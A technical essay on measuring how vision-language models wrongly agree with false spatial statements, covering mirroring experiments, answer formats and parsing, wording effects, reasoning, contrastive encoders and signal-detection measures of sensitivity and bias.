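Mirroring a photograph changes several things at once, so it can't show which of them the model relies on. Cui and colleagues separated them in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. The visual encoder in these models cuts the image into small patches and gives each a position code that marks its row and column. Left-right information could come from this code, from what the patches show (such as the direction an object faces), or from the position numbers and order of the image vectors in the language model.

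Researchers left every pixel in place and mirrored only the column positions in the visual encoder, so that a patch in column *w* of *W* columns, counted from 0, received position *W* − 1 − *w*. They compared the model's answer with the one it gave when the photograph itself was flipped. On 383 two-option left-right questions about photographs from CV-Bench, the answers agreed 93.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. Without the edit, agreement was between 6.3% and 19.8%.

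When a question has only two options, however, any disturbance that changes the answer turns "left" into "right" or the reverse. Shifting the column positions by half the image's width, which doesn't mirror them, also changed 78% to 84% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped photograph. What's Up questions are a stricter test because they offer four options. On these questions, mirroring the positions changed 72% to 95% of such answers to the opposite side, and most of the rest changed to "on" or "under". Randomly rearranging the columns seldom produced the opposite side in the Qwen models. Mirroring the position numbers inside the language model changed at most 2.8% of the CV-Bench answers, but this edit is so slight in Qwen2.5-VL that the result for that model is weak evidence.

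So these models have left-right information from the encoder, and it usually determines the answer. To find out why they still make mistakes, Cui and colleagues looked at the CV-Bench errors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, including errors about above and below. They did not run this analysis on Qwen3-VL, and they planned parts of it only after seeing the main results.

Of these errors, 64.3% matched the model's answer to a blank image. With two options, answers often match by coincidence, so the matches suggest that a model was falling back on a default only if they are more common among errors than among correct answers. This was true only for left-right questions in the two Qwen2.5-VL models (93.2% of errors against 62.5% of correct answers in the 3B model, and 65.8% against 49.9% in the 7B model). For above-below questions, and for InternVL3-2B, the matches are not evidence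 that a default caused the errors.

When the two objects exchanged roles in the question, the models kept the same answer in 64% to 93% of the cases they had gotten wrong, depending on the model and the relation. In these cases, a model that wrongly says the cup is to the right of the plate also says the plate is to the right of the cup. The second answer is correct only because the swap changed the correct answer.

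A blank image can't reveal all of these errors, because some depend on the particular pair of objects. The model may fail to connect the relation to the right object or to locate the objects. It may also ignore the reference object and answer based on which half of the picture the other object is in. If the cup and the plate are both in the right half, the model would then answer "right" for either of them. Role reversal alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

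### One item under every condition

Suppose the cup is to the left of the plate and both are in the left half of the photograph. The table shows the predicted answers of models that each follow one rule without exception, where T is TRUE and F is FALSE. "Cup left" stands for "The cup is to the left of the plate", and the other headings follow the same pattern.

| The model | Cup left, original | Cup right, original | Plate left, original | Cup left, places swapped | Cup left, mirrored | Cup right, mirrored | Cup right, grey image |
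|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses the image correctly | T | F | F | F | F | T | F |
| ignores the relation word | T | T | T | T | T | T | F |
| always says yes | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| can't see the relation and favours "left" | T | F | T | T | T | F | F |
| goes by the half the first object is in | T | F | T | T | F | T | F |
| sees left and right reversed | F | T | T | T | T | F | F |

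A model that judges only by which half of the image the cup is in passes the inversion test, the mirror test and the two combined. A tester who ran only those would conclude that the model compares the cup with the plate, when it ignores the plate's position. Role reversal and the location swap reveal this, so mirroring, though easy, doesn't replace the swap.

Two of the models accept every statement about a real picture and can be told apart only with the grey image. A model that uses the relation word but ignores which object comes first could give the same answers as the one that ignores the word, because every one of these pictures has something on the left and something on the right. The statement "The cup is under the plate" would distinguish them, because only the model that ignores the relation word would accept it.

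A model that answers TRUE in every condition may do so for several reasons. It may be unable to detect the spatial relation and lean towards yes, or it may detect the relation but have a bias towards answering yes anyway. A neutral left-or-right question can distinguish these two cases, since only a model that detects the relation should usually answer correctly. Deference to whoever makes the claim may also produce TRUE throughout, because none of these conditions changes who that is.

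Real models are less consistent than these rules, so the tester needs many items. A model that picks each answer at random with even odds will, on average, get all six conditions with a real picture right on one item in 64, or about three items in 200.

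## Asking for a verdict and reading the answer

How often a model wrongly agrees with a statement depends partly on how the tester asks for a verdict and reads the reply. To test whether a model accepts "The cup is to the right of the plate", a tester can ask it for TRUE or FALSE, ask it a yes/no question, or have it choose between the statement and its opposite. The tester can also add a third label for undecided claims, or let the model write freely and grade the text.

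### What each format can reveal

TRUE/FALSE and yes/no questions are suitable for measuring wrong agreement because they let a model accept both a statement and its opposite. But they include no option for cases where the model can't determine an object's position.

Asking the model to choose between "The cup is to the left of the plate" and "The cup is to the right of the plate" tests whether it can tell the two situations apart, as the neutral left-or-right question does, but can't show whether it would have accepted the false statement if given only that statement.

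The table gives the share of contradicted statements that three invented models would accept, or choose, in each format.

| Model | TRUE/FALSE | Choice between two statements | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the relation but agrees with any single statement | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Can't see the relation and answers at random | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Can't see the relation and avoids agreeing if it can | 0% | 50% | 0% |

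The last model looks perfect in two of the formats, although it cannot detect where the cup is. Presenting the same items both as single statements and as a choice identifies this model, as well as the one that detects the relation but agrees with the statement anyway.

Free answers can show what a fixed label hides, such as a model accepting the statement and then describing the cup as on the left. Someone has to interpret them, though, and a judge model that looks at the picture may make its own left-right mistakes. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026), a study of how written reasoning affects spatial answers, used two language models as judges in two roles. They extracted the relation a passage stated from the text alone, and they were also given the image when deciding whether its sentences were true. An audit with checked items needs only the text-only role, because the tester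 already knows where the cup is.

### A worked example with three labels

Zhang and Lu label a claim SUPPORTED if the recorded facts about a scene imply it, CONTRADICTORY if they imply its negation, and UNKNOWN if they imply neither. A program makes a contradicted claim from each supported one with a single edit, most often by swapping the two objects. The model receives the two claims in separate requests with the same images. It replies to each with a label, a confidence and a short reason in a fixed format.

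The benchmark has 10,948 such pairs and 2,500 undecided claims. About 69% of the pairs depend on a single fact, while the others require combining facts, comparing views or imagining a change. Some claims are about the number of objects, so the scores measure more than the ability to tell left from right.

The ten models with a full breakdown labelled between 1.24% and 67.96% of contradicted claims CONTRADICTORY. The table shows five of these models. The figures for supported claims follow from the paper's scores because the pairs contain equal numbers of supported and contradicted claims.

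| Model | Supported claims labelled correctly | Contradicted claims labelled correctly | Undecided claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2% | 1.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 72.5% | 35.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | 28.4% | 25.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.7% | 65.8% | 46.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 58.4% | 68.0% | 35.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 98.8% of the contradicted claims, but a miss can be an UNKNOWN or an unreadable output as well as agreement. The model labelled only about a third of the supported claims SUPPORTED. If it couldn't tell supported claims from contradicted ones, it would have accepted about a third of the contradicted ones too, and it probably labelled most of the others UNKNOWN. Qwen2.5-VL-32B seems more likely to lean towards agreement, but confirming this would require a breakdown of its misses by label. A three-label audit should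 therefore publish how often each kind of claim received each label, with a separate count for unreadable outputs.

The third label also reveals a drawback of training models to give firm verdicts. Zhang and Lu fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the benchmark's labels and on descriptions of the scenes. The share of test pairs with both verdicts right rose from 44.49% to 86.79%, but accuracy over all claims, including the undecided ones, rose only from 56.53% to 58.26%. Given the numbers of claims in the test set, the trained model labelled at most about 9% of the undecided claims correctly. A test with only TRUE and FALSE labels would have shown the improvement but not the poor performance on undecided claims.

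### Reading a verdict from text

The simplest way to read an answer is to search it for "true" or "false". This method counts "That is not true" as agreement because it contains "true", so a correct rejection is scored as an error. The same happens with "untrue", and with "unsupported" in a three-label test, because it contains "supported". A search for the letters "no" also matches "unknown" and "cannot".

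Matching whole words prevents some of these errors, but not the one with "not true". A model may also repeat the instruction ("TRUE or FALSE? FALSE") or write "Yes, the statement is false", where "yes" doesn't accept the statement. It is safer to request a one-word answer and accept only outputs that contain nothing else, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Outputs that fail this test can go to a second rule or a human reader, and any that are still ambiguous should count as unreadable.

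Models often follow an instruction to answer in one word. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, 99.4% of 152,788 answers to yes/no questions were a single word, and 369 (about 0.24%) didn't begin with yes or no. Those models answered questions about text, so VLMs may follow the instruction at a different rate.

"The cup appears to be on the left, so FALSE" is a clear rejection despite the cautious wording. "I can't determine their positions" is neither agreement nor rejection, so it needs its own category. Counting it as FALSE would overstate how well the model rejects false statements, and counting it as TRUE would record an agreement the model never gave. A refusal to discuss the picture at all needs another separate category.

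Parse coverage is the share of outputs from which the tester can read a verdict. Leaving out the unreadable outputs can change which model looks worse, as in this invented example with 100 contradicted statements per model.

| | TRUE | FALSE | Unreadable | Parse coverage | Wrong agreement, unreadable dropped | Wrong agreement, all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
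| Model B | 40 | 58 | 2 | 98% | 40.8% | 40% |

Model A looks worse than Model B when the tester drops unreadable answers, and better when they stay in the total. A's agreement rate would be 30% if none of its unreadable answers meant TRUE and 70% if all of them did, so the data only show that it lies in that range. For B, the range is 40% to 42%. Publishing these ranges is more honest than choosing a single rate that depends on how unreadable answers are counted.

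Unreadable answers are unlikely to be a random sample. A model may answer TRUE when it agrees but write a sentence when it disagrees, such as "The cup is actually on the left". A program that reads only the first word would then discard mostly rejections, which would raise the measured rate of incorrect agreement. An audit should therefore report parse coverage separately for true and contradicted statements.

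Zhang and Lu's results probably include a case of low coverage. Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking scored 2.72% on the claims that require imagining a change, whereas giving all of these claims the same label would have scored at least 11.7%, whichever label it was. Most likely, this model, which reasons at length before answering, often reached the limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) before it produced a label. Their scoring program kept a valid label when only the explanation after it was cut off, which is a good reason to request the label first, unless the tester wants reasoning before the verdict.

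### Comparing the probabilities of yes and no

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can skip the text and compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no" at the point where the answer begins. Every item then produces a verdict. The comparison also gives a graded score, which distinguishes a narrow yes from a confident one:

*m* = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The verdict is yes if *m* is above zero. P(yes) should include variants such as "Yes" and "YES", which are usually separate tokens.

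The method can produce a verdict that the model would not have written. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 90%, "TRUE" 3% and "FALSE" 1%. The comparison yields TRUE, but the model would probably have begun a sentence with "The", and that sentence might have rejected the statement. The tester should report the combined probability of "TRUE" and "FALSE", and check a sample of verdicts against the model's ordinary written answers.

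One remedy is to begin the answer for the model. Zhang appended "Answer: (" after the question and compared the probabilities of the option letters at that point. This makes a letter a natural continuation, but models can be biased toward a particular letter. When Zhang placed neutral filler text before "Answer: (" in the same reply, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points because the filler changed how readily the models chose one letter over the other. Ending the reply after the filler and starting a new one kept accuracy within 2.3 points of the original for all eight models in this comparison. So a difference of a few points between two prompts may come from their layout rather than their meaning.

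### Wording and the order of the options

Daniel Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with survey statements. Five models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in five wordings. One offered a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", one was a plain yes/no question, and the other three began with "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree".

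In English, both "Do you agree" and the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to no for every model. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. Braun concluded that the models tend to answer with the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

The "disagree" wording should show whether this is a lean towards a word or towards a position on the claim. Someone who accepts a claim answers yes to "Do you agree?" and no to "Do you disagree?", while someone who tends to say yes answers yes to both. The study reports that four of the five models answered no to "Do you disagree?" more often than they chose the second option in the neutral condition. But a no to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to the first option, not the second. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times out of 3,394 in the neutral condition. Consistent answers would have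 included 2,915 noes to "Do you disagree?", but it gave only 1,390.

Combining the answers to the "agree" and "disagree" wordings avoids this problem. A model with stable views and no lean would answer yes to half of the combined questions. In Braun's English counts, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.3-70B answered yes to between 60% and 65% of them, and GPT-4o to 49%. The first four models therefore leaned towards yes on this pair of wordings, which is hard to reconcile with a general lean towards no.

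The counts better fit a different pattern, in which all five models chose the second option more often in each of these three wordings than in the neutral one. The neutral question always listed the same option first, so a preference for whichever option comes first could have inflated that option's count. The data can't confirm this because Braun kept the order fixed. For an audit of VLMs, the study is good evidence that wording matters, but it only weakly indicates which way a given VLM will lean.

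Reversed wording is easy to apply to spatial statements. In the table, the cup is to the left of the plate, and the questions ask whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement about their positions.

| The model | Agree that it's right of the plate? | Disagree that it's right of the plate? | Agree that it's left of the plate? | Disagree that it's left of the plate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
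| judges correctly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| accepts every claim | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| always says yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| sees the relation but reads "disagree" as "agree" | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The true statement is necessary because a model may misread the reversed question. Without it, a tester could mistake the last model's two "no" answers for a bias towards "no".

The order of the options can change a model's score. Suppose a model follows the picture on 60% of items and picks the first option on the rest. It scores 100% if the true statement always comes first, 60% if it always comes second, and 80% if the order alternates. Asking every item in both orders and requiring both answers to be right gives 60%, the share of items on which the model follows the picture. The same check applies to the instruction "Answer TRUE or FALSE", which also lists one verdict first.

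A prompt can also fail because the model misunderstands the question. In a text-only test, Zhang and Lu asked models for the value after the first of two changes. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B got none of 96 questions right when the prompt named that stage only by a code, but all 96 right when it described the stage in words. But adding definitions and a final reminder reduced the 9B model's correct answers from 92 to 74 when the question asked for the value after both changes. A tester should try several wordings on practice items, fix one or two before the audit, and report the results for each.

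### What reasoning before the verdict does

Asking a model to reason first might reduce careless agreement. Zhang tested this on 15 open VLMs and six commercial ones, using two-option questions about depth and position. In the direct condition, the model answered immediately. In the other, it first wrote a short line of reasoning after "Let's think step by step."

Reasoning doesn't reliably make models less accurate. It clearly lowered accuracy in six of eight open models on the main set, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. But that set includes drawings of overlapping shapes in which the nearer shape is always larger, so a model can get the depth right from size alone. Without those drawings, three models lost accuracy and one gained. On a separate set of 767 questions about natural images, the accuracy of seven models changed by between −3.1 and +1.3 points, and none of the changes was clearly different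 from zero.

Reasoning before answering changes what the final answer depends on. Zhang took the reasoning a model had written about one picture, removed its concluding sentence, and gave the rest back to the model with a picture for which the correct answer was the opposite. If the model still used the image, its answer should have changed. Zhang measured how much more often the model gave the original answer with the original picture than with the opposite one. A difference of 100 points means the answer always follows the image, and 0 means it ignores the image. For left-right questions about photographs and their mirror images, the average over seven open models was 69.6 points when they answered directly and 3.4 points with the reasoning held fixed.

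So the answer mostly followed the relation written in the reasoning, which was sometimes false. Across three sets of images with overlapping objects, the direct answer was right but the answer after reasoning was wrong in 3,014 cases. In 57% of these, the reasoning ended with a false relation, typically the one the question had asked about. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B was correct on both pictures in an opposite pair when it answered directly. After reasoning, it described the hexagon in the question as being on top in both pictures and answered yes both times, so reasoning introduced the wrong agreement.

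In another 24% of the cases, the model wrote a true relation and then chose the wrong option. This happened mostly when the question reversed the relation. If a model has written that the cup is to the left of the plate, it still has to work out that "The plate is to the right of the cup" is true. The error rate at this step was 29.5% for reversed questions and 2.4% for questions that restated the written relation.

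Reasoning didn't lower the accuracy of the commercial models. When the new picture contradicted a correct relation they had written, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the picture. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang ran with their built-in reasoning turned off, followed their own text, as the open models did. Claude and GPT reasoned again before giving the final answer, which may let them recheck the image. The comparison doesn't prove this because it is between different models.

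An audit should therefore report direct answers and answers after reasoning separately, and keep the reasoning so that a text-only judge can extract the relation from it. Suppose the image shows a cup on the left, the statement puts it on the right, and the model answers TRUE. If the model wrote "the cup is to the right" in its reasoning, it wrote down a false relation, although it might have answered correctly if asked for a direct answer. If it wrote "the cup is to the left", the error came later, when it turned the relation into a verdict.

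### Why contrastive encoders need separate treatment

Contrastive encoders score how well a caption matches an image but don't output true or false, so *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (Herzig, Mendelson and colleagues, 2023) leaves CLIP out of its results on VSR's true/false items. To include such an encoder, a tester has to either set a threshold for the score or compare it with the score of a rival caption. The invented scores below show how these two rules can disagree when the cup is on the left in both photographs.

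| Photograph | Score for "left" | Score for "right" | Threshold of 0.25 | Rival caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 0.281 | 0.283 | Accepts both | Picks "right" |
| Busy kitchen | 0.224 | 0.221 | Rejects both | Picks "left" |

The incorrect agreement rate depends largely on where the tester sets the threshold. Lowering it to 0.20 in this example would make the encoder accept all four captions. A tester can choose the threshold using separate practice items, but if scores generally differ between plain and busy pictures, that difference would still affect the verdicts.

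Comparing a caption with a rival avoids the need for a threshold but forces the two verdicts to differ. An encoder that guesses therefore has an incorrect agreement rate of 50% but, apart from ties, a Spatial Consistency Score of 100%, while a generative VLM that guesses has a Spatial Consistency Score of 50%. For a fair comparison, the tester should give the generative VLM the same choice between two captions.

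An encoder can also score well on the rival-caption test by favoring one word. If it always scores "left" captions higher, it gets 50% when half of the photographs show the cup on the left, but 80% when four fifths do. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, removed this advantage by keeping the caption fixed and comparing two images' scores for it. They did this with pairs of What's Up photographs, and also compared each photograph with its mirror image.

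Even with a fixed caption, a model may favor certain images whatever the caption says, so the study repeated the mirror test with the opposite caption. With the correct caption, an encoder called DFN-B preferred the real photograph to its mirror image 63.1% of the time, which looks better than chance. But it did so 62.1% of the time with the opposite caption, so it was mostly favoring photographs that hadn't been mirrored.

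After this correction, all ten encoders in the study, including several versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2, were at chance on left and right. A search through a million captions found no pair that worked reliably for nine of the encoders, so an unlucky choice of words doesn't explain their results. For the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, the best pair reached about 68% on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

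Yet the information was often present in the image vector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou isolated the part of this vector that changes sign when the photograph is mirrored, ½(*v* − *v*′), where *v*′ is the vector of the mirror image. A simple classifier trained on this part told left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. CLIP's ordinary scoring can't use this information because it compares captions through the difference between their scores:

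*v·t*(left) − *v·t*(right) = *v·*(*t*(left) − *t*(right))

This works only if the difference between the caption vectors points in roughly the same direction as the difference between left and right images. For all ten encoders, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine between −0.08 and 0.08.

The captions also have a weakness. Garg and Shani found that a classifier trained on CLIP's caption vectors could tell a sentence from its role-reversed version only 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that result may be partly due to plausibility, since "cup on table" is a more likely description than "table on cup".

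On cluttered photographs, the image vector itself seems to lack the relation. For left-right items from VSR, a classifier trained on the whole vector scored between 47.5% and 52.7%. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou could still recover much of the relation from the encoder's patch vectors, which describe small areas of the image before the encoder condenses them into one vector. A readout from the patches scored between 72% and 75% on a subset of the same left-right items.

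A contrastive encoder's failure to distinguish left from right doesn't show that a generative VLM built on it can't detect the relation. LLaVA-1.5, for example, takes CLIP's patch vectors as input and doesn't use CLIP's similarity score.

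## Measuring wrong agreement apart from a habit of saying yes

Once a tester has a verdict for each statement, there are four possible outcomes. The model has accepted or rejected a true statement, or it has accepted or rejected a contradicted one. The incorrect agreement rate (IAR) uses only the contradicted statements:

*F* = contradicted statements called TRUE / all contradicted statements

Statisticians call this the false-positive rate. The matching figure for true statements is the true-acceptance rate, which many papers call recall or the hit rate:

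*H* = true statements called TRUE / all true statements

Two other common scores combine *H*, the share of true statements the model agrees with, and *F*, the share of contradicted statements it agrees with. The yes rate is *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*, where *p* is the share of statements that are true. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on true statements and on contradicted ones, which equals ½[*H* + (1 − *F*)] if every output contains a verdict. The table shows four invented models on a test with equal numbers of true and contradicted statements.

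| Model | True-acceptance rate (*H*) | Incorrect agreement rate (*F*) | Yes rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers TRUE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Always answers FALSE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The model that always answers FALSE has an incorrect agreement rate of zero, the best possible, although its answers don't depend on the image. An audit that published only this rate would rank that model first. It would also rank A and B equally, although B accepts true statements no more often than false ones.

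The yes rate identifies the two constant models, but it means little unless the reader knows what share of the statements were true. If a quarter were true, a perfect model would say yes 25% of the time. A model that said yes 45% of the time would be saying yes too often, even though most of its answers were no.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists developed signal-detection theory to study how people detect faint signals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, and describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For a spatial test, suppose the model computes a number *x* for how well the picture supports the statement and answers TRUE if *x* is above a threshold *c*.

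The usual version of the theory assumes that *x* follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is *d′*/2 for true statements and −*d′*/2 for contradicted ones. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version for people judging whether they have seen an item before. For spatial statements it gives

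*H* = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

*F* = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

where Φ(*u*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *u*. Let *z* be the inverse of Φ, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Applying *z* to both equations gives *z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z*(*F*) = −*d′*/2 − *c*. Subtracting these removes *c*, and adding them removes *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

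The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, and it is zero for a model that accepts true and false statements equally often. The criterion, *c*, is negative for a model that leans towards yes and positive for one that leans towards no.

For Model A, *z*(90%) = 1.282 and *z*(30%) = −0.524, so *d′* is about 1.81 and *c* about −0.38. For Model B, both values are −0.524, so *d′* is 0 and *c* is 0.52. The two models have the same incorrect agreement rate, but only A distinguishes true statements from false ones. A is biased towards yes and B towards no.

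The next table keeps the sensitivity at 1.81 and changes only the criterion.

| Criterion (*c*) | True-acceptance rate | Incorrect agreement rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 97% | 54% | 72% |
| −0.38 | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| 0.38 | 70% | 10% | 80% |
| 1.00 | 46% | 3% | 72% |

The incorrect agreement rate falls from 54% to 3%, although the model is equally good at telling true from false in every row.

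Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, report a case where the distinction matters. In one task from their benchmark, Bio-VQA, 18 open models judged whether two wildlife photographs, shown side by side, were of the same animal. Half of the pairs were. On randomly chosen pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a *d′* of 0.655, nearly as high as the 0.696 of Qwen3-VL-32B, which is about ten times its size. But the smaller model's accuracy was only 55.9%, compared with 63.6% for the larger one. With the same *d′* and no preference for either answer, the smaller model would have reached about 62.8%, so most of the gap comes from its preference for one answer.

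In Bio-VQA, 17 of the 18 models had a negative criterion, meaning a bias towards answering yes, and the criterion became more negative as the pairs got harder. LLaVA-1.5 shows the same pattern on the relation questions of Wu and colleagues. On plain questions it accepted 96.9% of true relations and about 55% of false ones (calculated from its yes rate), which gives a *d′* of 1.73 and a *c* of −1.00. When coloured boxes marked the objects, *d′* fell to 0.46 and *c* to −1.47.

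Sensitivity can also be negative. Bio-VQA's hardest pairs were different animals that looked alike and photographs of the same animal that looked different. On these pairs, 17 of the 18 models had a *d′* below zero, from −0.93 to −0.09, because they relied on overall resemblance, which pointed to the wrong answer. In a spatial test, a model that reads depth backwards would also have a negative *d′*. Such a model has information about the relation but misinterprets it, whereas a model with a *d′* of zero may have none.

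### Rates of 0% and 100%

A model that rejects every contradicted statement has an *F* of 0, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a yes and half a no to the counts. If the model accepts *k* of *n* statements, the tester uses

(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

instead of *k*/*n*. Rayeed and colleagues apply this to all their rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people trying to tell AI teammates from human ones, applies it only to rates of exactly 0 or 1. The choice can affect a comparison between audits. For a model that accepts one contradicted statement in 100, *z*(*F*) is −2.33 without the correction and −2.17 with it, which makes *d′* differ by about 0.15.

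With the correction, a perfect model's *d′* depends on the size of the test: it is 5.16 with 100 statements of each kind and 6.58 with 1,000 of each. Unequal numbers of true and contradicted statements cause a different error. With 100 true and 50 contradicted statements, a model that always answers TRUE gets corrected rates of 99.5% and 99.0%, which give a *d′* of about 0.25 even though its answers don't distinguish the two kinds of statement. Using equal numbers of each avoids this second error.

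A strong bias toward one answer can make sensitivity nearly impossible to estimate. A model with a *d′* of 1.81 and a *c* of −3 accepts almost every true statement and about 98% of contradicted ones. If it accepts all 100 true statements and 98 of 100 contradicted ones, the corrected estimate of *d′* is about 0.6, a third of the real value. For a model like this, a neutral left-or-right question is more informative than additional TRUE/FALSE items.

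Even without such extremes, reporting *d′* to two decimal places overstates its precision. With 100 statements of each kind, Model A's *d′* has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 if the statements are independent. Statements about the same photograph usually aren't independent. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole photographs from the test with replacement and recalculating *d′* each time.

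### What the calculation assumes

*H* and *F* alone can't show whether the evidence varies equally for true and contradicted statements. Suppose *x* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for true statements, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for contradicted ones. With the threshold at 0.5, the formula gives a *d′* of 0.83. At 1.5, it gives 1.17, although the evidence is the same. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can check for unequal variation by recalculating *d′* at several thresholds on the margin between yes and no.

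The theory also assumes that anything that changes a model's readiness to say yes moves *c* and leaves *d′* unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models judging texts and found that it held approximately, but that the criterion depended on the prompt as well as the model. The study told models how common one class of text was and measured how far their answers moved. In a post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, the log-odds of the answer moved by 10.65 with one wording of this information and by 5.61 with another. A criterion from a spatial audit therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and the audit should publish that prompt.

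Pooling results across spatial relations can produce a *d′* that describes none of them. Suppose a model accepts 90% of both true and false left-right statements, so its *d′* is 0. It accepts 90% of true above-below statements and 10% of false ones, for a *d′* of 2.56. With equal numbers of statements for each relation, the pooled rates are 90% and 50%, and *d′* is 1.28. A reader who saw only the pooled value could not tell that the model fails completely on left and right.

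A model can have a positive *d′* without using the picture if the true statements are more plausible than the contradicted ones, because it can tell them apart using general knowledge. Recalculating *d′* with mismatched images and the original labels shows how much of the sensitivity depends on the right picture.

These measures also can't fully separate the four explanations for a wrong TRUE. A model that can't detect the relation and a model that doesn't use the relation word both have a *d′* near zero, because neither accepts true statements more often than inverted ones. A habit of saying yes and deference to the speaker both produce a negative *c*, and either can occur with a *d′* well above zero. To separate the explanations further, the tester has to change the objects, the picture or the person who seems to be making the claim.

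### When training changes the lean

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, trained six VLMs from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families on 30,000 pairs of responses. Each pair had a correct response and a version in which GPT-4o had changed a detail, for example by describing a man "standing next to the baby elephant" as far away from it. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the correct response more probable relative to the edited one. The team used equal numbers of yes and no answers for the yes/no questions in the training data because their source data contained mostly yes answers.

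Wadhawan and colleagues compared the models on NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that call for different answers. Before this training, the models favoured yes, even on questions whose right answer was no. Afterwards, the models tended to favour no, LLaVA-1.5-13B most clearly. The researchers attribute the change to better perception and reasoning.

The scores support some improvement in perception. All six models gained 0.8 to 3.3 points on NaturalBench and 0.6 to 2.5 points on CV-Bench, which includes questions about spatial relations and counting. But better perception can't explain the whole change. When half of the right answers are yes, better perception alone would move the yes rate towards 50% but not past it. A yes rate below 50% on such a test means that *H* + *F* is less than 1, which makes *c* positive. So the models that came to favour no must also have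 changed their criterion.

If training moved Model A's criterion from −0.38 to 0.38 without changing its sensitivity, its incorrect agreement rate would fall from 30% to 10%, but its true-acceptance rate would also fall, from 90% to 70%. Anyone who claims that training has reduced wrong agreement should therefore publish the true-acceptance rate before and after training.

### Rates for three open models

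Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *RECAP* to calculate all of these measures for three open models. They used the 1,249 statements about left and right, vertical position, depth, and containment from a VSR test set of 2,195. They also used 3,280 statements from What's Up, four for each of 820 photographs, with one true statement in each group of four. They read each verdict from the model's probabilities of yes and no.

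The yes rates and the range of incorrect agreement rates below come from the paper. The true-acceptance rates, *d′* and *c* are approximate values calculated from its counts.

| Model | Statements | Yes rate | True-acceptance rate | Incorrect agreement rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VSR | 53.3% | 81% | 21.8% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | What's Up | 44.5% | 96% | 27.4% | 2.3 | −0.6 |
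| InternVL3.5-8B | VSR | 92.5% | 98% | 86.3% | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | What's Up | 83.7% | 99% | 78.4% | 1.7 | −1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VSR | 79.3% | 90% | 67.2% | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | What's Up | 75.7% | 96% | 68.8% | 1.3 | −1.1 |

About 53% of the VSR statements were true, compared with 25% of the What's Up statements. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes less often on What's Up than on VSR, but it was biased towards yes only on What's Up. Its incorrect agreement rate was also higher on What's Up, although it was better at telling true statements from false ones there.

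InternVL3.5-8B agreed with more false statements than LLaVA-1.5-7B on both sets, but on What's Up it was better at telling true statements from false ones. (The difference in *d′* on VSR is too small to mean much.) A second result from the same study supports this. Liu, Qiu and colleagues also counted whichever of the four statements about each What's Up photograph had the strongest support as the model's choice. A general lean towards yes can't affect this choice much, because it raises the support for all four. InternVL3.5-8B chose correctly for 65.0% of the photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B for 56.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B for 93.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

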